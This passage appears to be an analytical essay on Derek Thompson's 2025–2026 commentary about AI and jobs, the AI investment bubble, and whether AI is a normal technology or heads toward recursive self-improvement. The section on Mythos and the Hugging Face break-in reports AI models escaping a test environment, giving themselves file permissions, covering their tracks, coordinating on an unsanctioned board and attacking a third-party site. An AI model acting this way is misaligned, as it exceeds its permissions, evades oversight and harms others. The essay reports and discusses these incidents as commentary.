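The first is that AI can help install itself. People had to wire every factory and home for electricity, a point Tyrangiel credits to Korinek and others, whereas a company can now ask a coding tool such as Claude Code to connect an AI system to its data and fix what goes wrong. This removes one cause of delay but does less about the others, since a firm with long contracts and settled habits may adopt AI about as slowly as owners of steam-powered factories adopted electricity.

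His other reason was pressure from investors. Chief executives told Tyrangiel that they liked their workforce and would rather move slowly, but that they had spent billions on AI and investors wanted results now. The quickest way to show results is to cut jobs, even if the automation is not yet good enough. Tyrangiel found this more worrying than the speed of the technology. Investor pressure is a plausible reason for layoffs to come early, but a weaker reason for them to last, because a firm that dismisses people it still needs will have to hire again.

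Thompson's reliance on history is a little surprising from the writer who compared workers to horses in "A World Without Work".

### Imas, Trammell and what people would buy

In *The Case Against the AI Job Apocalypse*, Thompson told Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, that they would spend most of the interview on "why we think the prediction of an AI jobs apocalypse is implausible". (Klein reached much the same conclusion that month in *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen*.) But Thompson first asked Imas for the best case on the other side.

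Imas began with David Ricardo, who at first expected the machines of the Industrial Revolution to benefit everyone by making goods cheaper. Ricardo changed his mind in a chapter titled "On Machinery", where he worried about what would happen to the workers machines replaced. His fear did not come true, but Paul Samuelson defended the theory in his 1989 paper "Ricardo Was Right".

The usual answer to Ricardo is that when goods get cheaper, people spend the savings on something else, which creates jobs there. In 1900 about 40 percent of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2 percent do. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much of it, and money and workers moved into manufacturing and then services. Imas thinks the best modern argument for a jobs apocalypse comes from the economist Philip Trammell, who asks what happens if machines also make the "something else". A superintelligent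 system could keep inventing immersive entertainment, new foods and things nobody has thought of. If people always wanted the next invention, the share of spending that went to human workers could shrink towards zero.

Imas replies that people often pay for human involvement itself, and he calls the part of the economy where they do so the relational sector. His main example is Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making to save money, then reversed course and hired more baristas per store. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas quotes the chief executive crediting handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and "the return of great seats". The example is weaker than it looks, because a machine could presumably provide the ceramic cups and the seats.

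A hypothetical household shows what Imas and Trammell disagree about. It has an income of 100 and spends 50 on machine-made goods and 50 on human services. Then machine-made goods become 90 percent cheaper, so what used to cost 50 now costs 5.

| What the household does | Spent on machine-made goods | Left for human services |
|---|---|---|
| Before the price falls | 50 | 50 |
| Buys three times as many machine-made goods | 15 | 85 |
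| Buys twelve times as many, because there are new varieties | 60 | 40 |

Automation shifts the household's spending towards human workers if the household buys less than ten times as many goods, and away from them if it buys more. If prices fell by another 90 percent and the household again bought twelve times as many goods, it would spend 72 on them and have only 28 left for human services. The dispute therefore depends on how strongly demand responds when machine-made goods get cheaper and more varied. More spending on human services could create more jobs or, if workers are scarce, raise pay, so Baumol's cost disease can benefit workers.

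The example makes two large assumptions. The first is that machine-made goods involve no labour, but at present they do. Trammell told Patel that about half of the value of American computers and electronics still goes to labour across the whole supply chain, so a boom in demand for such goods also employs people. The second is that the household still has its income of 100. If its members lose their wages, they cannot spend the savings on anyone else's services. Imas recognises this danger, and showed in an earlier essay how an economy could shrink if displaced workers had no money and the owners of capital already had all they wanted.

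Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* shows how human services could come to take almost all spending, before arguing against that idea. He supposes that a person's satisfaction is 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people only one. But each additional good is worth less than the one before, so the price of machine-made goods falls as machines multiply, while the number of workers per person stays about the same. If L stays at 1, human services receive about 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10.

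Trammell thinks the formula fails in practice because it holds the range of goods fixed. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used it to predict that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend nearly everything on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and singers still receive a negligible share. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today because competitors kept inventing other drinks. He adds that human services take time to enjoy, so people might skip even a free concert if the machine-made alternative were good enough.

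Imas thinks singers are the wrong test case. Doctors spend much of their day on insurance forms and calls to pharmaceutical companies. AI could take over all of that, and if patients would still pay more to hear a diagnosis from a person, the doctor would keep a job in the relational sector. He counts nearly 50 million Americans already working in education, care, hospitality and similar services. He also has an answer to Thompson's horse example, because people didn't care what pulled the plough but patients may care a good deal who delivers a diagnosis.

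Imas has some experimental evidence that people value human work differently from AI work. In one study, people bid for art prints, and being the only copy rather than one of many added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print but 21 percent to that of an AI-made one. This is good evidence about art, which people often buy because of who made it, but weak evidence about whether anyone wants a human to prepare their tax return. Imas also points out that rich households spend disproportionately on dining out, entertainment and education. Trammell objected in a comment under the essay that this shows what richer people choose from today's goods, not what they would choose once AI had invented better ones.

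Computing offers evidence for both of them. Patel cited work by the economist Chad Jones showing that the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen even though the number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold, as Imas would hope. But Nvidia's advanced H100 chip cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, because better AI models had made computing more valuable. Imas said that nobody has good data on how demand responds to price across the economy, and called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect it. Trammell thinks machines will probably win, but says it could go either way.

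Neither economist is really predicting mass unemployment. Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall and claims only that it will remain substantial. Trammell expects the share to approach zero but thinks wages might still rise in absolute terms, because a small share of an enormous economy can be a lot of money. He worries more about extreme inequality and the power that would come with it. So the argument that Imas offered as the best case for a jobs apocalypse is mainly about who would own the wealth, which was also Konczal's main question in 2015.

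### The figures in late 2026

By the end of 2026 there was no sign of mass unemployment. The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November, lower than when Thompson spoke to Imas, although hiring had stalled and HRD America reported that payrolls had shrunk by 6,000. About 10 million more Americans would have to be out of work for the rate to reach even the bottom of Amodei's range.

Companies have blamed AI for far too few layoffs to amount to mass unemployment. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 5 million people who leave or lose a job in the country every month, by Klein's figures. The count could be too high, since a company that hired too many people in the pandemic may prefer to blame AI when it explains layoffs to investors.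 It could also be too low, because it leaves out merged roles and vacancies that firms never advertise. Human resources executives see more of AI's effect there than in layoffs, according to a brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. The Stanford payroll study likewise found that young workers lost ground through reduced hiring.

These figures count against the fast scenario so far, and they support Thompson's judgement in May about the near term. They can't settle what AGI would do, because employment in Korinek's model stays healthy until automation is far advanced, and Trammell's argument is about an economy where machines can do everything people can. The unemployment rate also wouldn't reveal a repeat of what happened to the telephone operators. Imas told Patel that a slow "drip" of people into worse-paid jobs could be among the worst outcomes politically, because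 governments respond to emergencies and this would never look like one.

Brian Merchant, a journalist who is highly critical of the AI industry, thinks AI is already making the jobs people still have worse. In *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, Merchant (2026) writes that AI has not replaced tens of millions of workers and is instead "mostly making them miserable". He cites a report by Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers, which found that workers were growing more negative about AI, and he blames bosses who push it on them. Reviews can show that people resent AI at work, but not how much worse it has made their jobs, and unhappy employees may be more likely to write them. Thompson had cared about what work is like since his essay on workism, but he and his guests spent most of their time on whether people would have work and what it would pay.

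## Bubble, normal technology or superintelligence? Thompson on AGI, 2025 and 2026

AI companies can keep building more capable systems only while investors or customers pay for them. For much of 2025, Thompson doubted that the money would last. He thought AI was useful but also a bubble, with companies spending far more on it than they could earn back in time. In *This Is How the AI Bubble Will Pop* (Thompson, 2025), he compared AI to the railways and broadband internet, and predicted that it would "rise first, crash second, and eventually change the world".

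### Useful and still a bubble

Thompson took this pattern from the economist Carlota Perez. In her account, a new general-purpose technology first attracts speculative money. Companies can't match their spending to demand that doesn't exist yet, so they build too much and the market crashes. Other firms then learn to use the technology, and a long period of growth follows.

Paul Kedrosky, an investor and writer, persuaded Thompson that AI was in the speculative stage. Thompson interviewed him in September 2025 for The Ringer's *This Is How the AI Bubble Could Burst*. Kedrosky's favourite comparison is with the railways, which were a very good idea even though American companies eventually abandoned about half of the track they laid in the peak years.

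Thompson based his own case mostly on comparing spending with revenue. Technology companies were on course to spend about $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while American consumers were paying $12 billion a year for AI services. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the revenue figure leaves out businesses and foreign customers. Two weeks later, in *Why AI Is Not a Bubble*, Thompson (2025) used a fairer estimate by the investor and writer Azeem Azhar, who put total AI revenue at about $60 billion. Spending was still six or seven times revenue, compared with about four times for telecoms companies in the dot-com boom and two times for the railways in the 1870s.

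By then Thompson had begun to doubt his position, mainly because so many people shared it. He invited Azhar onto his Ringer podcast, *Plain English with Derek Thompson*, for an episode called "Everybody Thinks AI Is a Bubble. What If They're Wrong?" In the episode notes, he says he hates agreeing with everybody else and wonders whether there is "a bubble of people calling AI a bubble". Azhar thought there was, although some of the best evidence for an AI bubble had come from his own figures.

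Disliking a consensus is a poor reason to abandon it. It would be a better reason if investors had acted on the consensus, because share prices would then already reflect it. But Thompson pointed out that investors were still buying, and that by one estimate AI companies accounted for more than 70 percent of that year's gains in American shares.

That November he wrote a guide to the debate with Timothy B. Lee, who edits the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee and Thompson (2025), in *Six reasons to think there's an AI bubble*, present the arguments that people kept repeating and say where each is weak. Three of them show how they do it:

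- **Circular deals.** Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, had announced a large investment in OpenAI, which would buy Nvidia's chips. Lee and Thompson imagine Tim lending Derek $10 to buy Tim's lemonade. If Derek never returns, Tim has only moved his own money around, but if Derek likes the lemonade and keeps buying, the loan was a good bet.
- **Chips that wear out.** Companies spread the cost of chips over five or six years. If they have to replace them after two, they are overstating their profits. But customers were still renting A100 chips, which Nvidia first sold in 2020, so five years seemed reasonable.
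- **Productivity.** METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave 16 programmers 246 tasks and decided at random which ones they could use AI for. The programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster, but they took 19 percent longer with it. Lee and Thompson thought this was among the best evidence for the sceptics. They also cite a later study of 32 organisations, where programmers became 26 to 39 percent more productive after adopting an AI coding agent.

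### What changed his mind

When Kedrosky returned to the podcast in March 2026, Thompson said that Kedrosky had "utterly convinced me" in September but that he had since changed his mind a little (The Ringer, *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question*, 2026). In a newsletter post of the same name, Thompson explained that he had been very certain of a bubble because he thought revenue couldn't possibly rise as fast as spending (Thompson, 2026). Then, in late 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI released new agents, AI systems that carry out long projects on their own. Anthropic's annual rate of revenue rose from $9 billion in December to nearly $20 billion in March, according to the show notes on Play Podcasts' *Plain English with Derek Thompson*. This was a much better reason to reconsider than the one he had in October, because it bore directly on his assumption about revenue.

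Kedrosky was not persuaded. They discussed the possibility that the revenue was a temporary surge that would fade once most software engineers had adopted the tools.

Something like that seemed to be starting in May. Agents work in loops, planning, acting and checking, and each step uses tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. A consultant said one client had spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. Some firms had ranked employees by how many tokens they used, which rewarded waste. In *The AI Boom Has Entered Its 'Wait, Is This Worth It?' Era*, Thompson (2026) accepted that a backlash could end the boom, but he leaned towards seeing the backlash as the trial and error that follows any new technology. He thought the outcome depended on whether the tools were worth their price, which nobody could yet say.

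Williams (2026), in *19 charts that explain the state of AI*, reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft spent $230 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 118 percent more than a year earlier. Over the first nine months of the year, this spending equaled 2.3 percent of American GDP. Williams thinks the case for a bubble is weaker than it was in 2025, largely because AI revenue has grown even faster than investment.

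But revenue can grow faster than spending while the gap between them widens. Suppose spending doubles from $400 billion to $800 billion and revenue triples from $60 billion to $180 billion. Spending falls from nearly seven times revenue to about four and a half times, but the gap grows from $340 billion to $620 billion, and somebody has to finance it. In 2025 the largest companies could do so from their profits, which was a leading argument against a bubble. Williams finds that Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more than their operations bring in, so they depend more on lenders and shareholders, who can lose confidence. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that in November the market fell so far during a crisis over Nvidia's leadership that President Trump intervened to reinstate its chief executive.

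Thompson has not gone back to predicting a crash, but he doesn't seem to have ruled one out. The evidence from late 2026 supports his change of mind about revenue, though it doesn't show that the investment will pay off.

### Four questions

People often took Thompson's talk of a bubble for a low opinion of the technology. AI builders and investors in San Francisco yelled at him for it, "somewhat playfully", while he worried that journalists on the East Coast saw him as a mindless booster. In his February 2026 post on AI and jobs, Thompson concluded that people were having four arguments at once:

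- **Is AI useful?** He compares it to a light bulb that gives some people a million watts and leaves others in the dark. Programmers told him it had transformed their work, friends in television and marketing said it kept disappointing them, and he thought both groups might be right.
- **Can it think?** Some people doubt that AI does anything like human thought, which combines memory, sense, prediction and taste.
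- **Is it a bubble?** This depends on how soon the revenue arrives.
- **Is it good or bad?** The investor Marc Andreessen says AI will save the world, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky says that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Other people mainly fear that it will make art and relationships worse.

Thompson blames the confusion partly on a cultural divide, since much of the country distrusts Silicon Valley and anything it promises. People also treat an answer to one question as an answer to another, reasoning that AI can't be useful because it can't think. But it can help a scientist draft a paper whether or not it thinks.

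The division explains how Thompson could praise AI and still expect a crash. But it doesn't treat how capable AI will become as a separate question. Yudkowsky's warning is about systems that don't exist yet, so someone who shares all his values could still dismiss it because they expect progress to slow down. In May, Thompson turned to the disagreement over how far AI will progress.

### Is AI a normal technology?

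In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) starts with "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect society to adopt and absorb AI much as it did electricity and the internet. Thompson uses past technologies to show how much upheaval this allows. Railways produced bubbles and monopolies. The combustion engine destroyed farm jobs while other work grew. Meatpacking and coal mining were dangerous until regulation made them safer, and locks and lockpicks have improved together without causing a global catastrophe.

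He thinks this fits much of the evidence so far, including average economic growth and rising employment among radiologists. He calls the essay "one of the best and wisest pieces of writing I've seen about AI".

In a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) explained why he expects the process to be slow. AI affects the economy in four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people begin to use the products, and finally organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. The last stage takes decades. Tyrangiel had told Thompson that factory owners were slow to give up steam. They also took about 40 years to learn to rearrange their factories around electricity.

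He also argues that capability tests make AI look more ready than it is. An agent that scores 70 percent might succeed every time on 70 percent of tasks, so a firm could safely give it those. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, which would make it useless for automation. His team found that the accuracy of leading models rose sharply over about two years, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

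Thompson also asks whether the view of AI as a normal technology could be wrong. The other side expects AI systems to learn to build better AI systems, which would build better ones in turn. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could quickly lead to superintelligence. Thompson contrasts it with cars, which changed the world but didn't turn themselves into fighter jets. He reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60 percent chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028.

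Clark (2026) makes a more precise claim in *Import AI 455*, putting the chance at 60 percent or more that, by the end of 2028, there will be an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. He has an obvious interest in people thinking AI is powerful, but he relies mainly on public evidence. In 2022 the best models succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 30 seconds. By early 2026 they succeeded about as often at tasks that take 12 hours. Anthropic also asks its models to speed up the training of a small language model. A researcher needs four to eight hours to make the training four times faster, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster. Models were less good at further training a small model. The best scored 25 to 28 percent, compared with 51 percent for human researchers.

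Clark concedes that AI can't yet come up with radical new ideas, but he doubts that it needs to. He thinks the field mostly advances when people make a system larger, see what breaks and fix it.

Clark's 60 percent covers only the first step towards the future Thompson describes. A system might build a successor that is only slightly better. If each generation improved by half as much as the one before, all the later gains together would never exceed the first. Clark expects much more than that. In a lecture he published as *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026), he said that self-improvement would utterly transform the economy and that AI "cannot be treated as a normal technology". But his figures are evidence that AI can do more and more of the engineering, and they give little indication of how large the later gains would be.

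Narayanan accepts that AI self-improvement could be a break with the past, after which his framework might no longer hold. But he thinks people use the term for very different things, from a program that automatically tests small changes to one that replaces every AI researcher in the world. He expects self-improvement to help most with what computers can check, such as speed, and least with creativity. Even a superintelligent system would have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

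He also said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great human scientific inventions. That is no longer true in mathematics, where Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, as Mowshowitz also reports. But a computer can check a proof, so the result is compatible with Narayanan's distinction. Much now depends on whether AI research is more like proving a theorem or choosing which theorem is worth proving. Nearly all of Clark's examples can be scored, which helps explain why he is more confident.

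Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated their position that month in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume it will end in superintelligence. They still think people and organisations will set the pace, and they want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient. So the two camps are closer than Thompson's essay suggests. Both think AI may soon do much of AI research, and they disagree mostly about what would follow.

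Thompson believes that the most urgent disputes over AI policy are really about whether AI is a normal technology. This fits some of them. *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026), a guide published in November 2026, gives both sides of the argument over selling advanced chips to China. The case for selling assumes that AI resembles electricity, so that it matters more whose technology the world uses than who briefly has the best model. But the case against relies heavily on surveillance and weapons, which are reasons for caution even if AI never improves itself. Many candidates in that month's elections also campaigned against data centres, according to Williams, and a voter can object to the noise or the electricity bill without any opinion about superintelligence.

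### Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in

In April 2026 Thompson discussed Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had decided was too dangerous to release to the public, with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose in The Ringer's *The Most Powerful and Dangerous AI Model Yet* (2026). Roose explained that the model was extremely good at finding software flaws that even the software's makers didn't know about. Anthropic said the model had found such flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to about 40 companies so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

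Thompson asked how "freaked out" people should be. He read out a JPMorgan analysis of the model's bad behaviour, which included getting onto the internet and emailing a researcher who was eating a sandwich in a park. The model had also given itself permission to edit a file and covered its tracks. Roose's answer was mostly about hackers who might use such a model against banks, hospitals and governments. In the episode notes, Thompson raises the suspicion that Anthropic was advertising, and replies that independent tests showed the largest jump in capability in three years. Those tests are good evidence that the model was powerful, but they don't show how dangerous it was or whether Anthropic also welcomed the publicity.

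In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. METR found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, published in September, Thompson (2026) describes how the agents wrote to one another about cheating and erasing the evidence, but he was just as struck by the people who build them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had urged a global pause. More than 1,000 people, many of them senior figures at the labs, had signed a letter warning that AI could outrun human control, but most of them then went back to work on more powerful AI.

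Thompson imagines a future species reading these warnings the way researchers read the agents' messages. He writes that it might conclude the humans were "delusional, misaligned" and convinced they had no choice. Just after he wrote this, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused the labs of gambling with people's lives. Thompson says Coxon's attitude is common among people who build AI.

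A less strange explanation for the builders' behaviour is that a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still think that stopping alone would just give a rival the lead. Clark says roughly that a coordinated global slowdown would probably be good, but that without one, commercial and national competition keeps everyone going. This reasoning makes the builders less irrational than Thompson's imaginary readers would think, but what they are building is just as dangerous if their fears are right.

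They fear self-improvement most. Clark argues that repetition makes it risky because errors can compound with each generation. If a method for keeping AI systems to their makers' intentions is 99.9 percent accurate, compounding would reduce its accuracy to about 95 percent after 50 generations and 61 percent after 500. Thompson explains the fear clearly, but he treats whether it is justified as a separate question and asks whether it might rest on misconceptions about AI and China.

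### Forecasts and commitments

The most confident case for self-improvement under Thompson's name is in the November guide, which he also published on his own site as *How to Sound Like an Expert in the 5 Biggest AI Debates* (Thompson and Lee, 2026). One heading states that self-improvement is possible and coming fast. Thompson and Lee wrote this as one side of a debate for readers to argue over Thanksgiving dinner, so it isn't evidence of what either of them believes.

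That side lists what would have to be true if self-improvement were near. AI would have to write better code every few months, move from narrow tasks to open-ended ones, and take over more of engineers' work with no loss of quality. Researchers at the labs would also have to consider its work better than that of the best human coders. All of this could be true without self-improvement, because these conditions are mainly about engineering and don't establish whether AI can decide what research is worth doing.

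There is some evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a METR report that Anthropic commissioned on its own progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio is wary because Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the published version and was about to sell shares to the public. Even if the estimate is right, it describes people working faster with AI, which falls short of AI working without them.

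Thompson does not appear to have forecast when AGI will arrive or estimated how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. He has said that self-improving AI could develop "terrifying capabilities" if the people who expect superintelligence are right. This caution fits his rule of describing the present rather than predicting the future, but it fits less well with his March 2026 statement that he tries to make falsifiable predictions about AI, at the risk of changing his mind often. He did that with the bubble, naming the assumption his prediction depended on and reconsidering when it failed, but he hasn't yet done the same for AGI.
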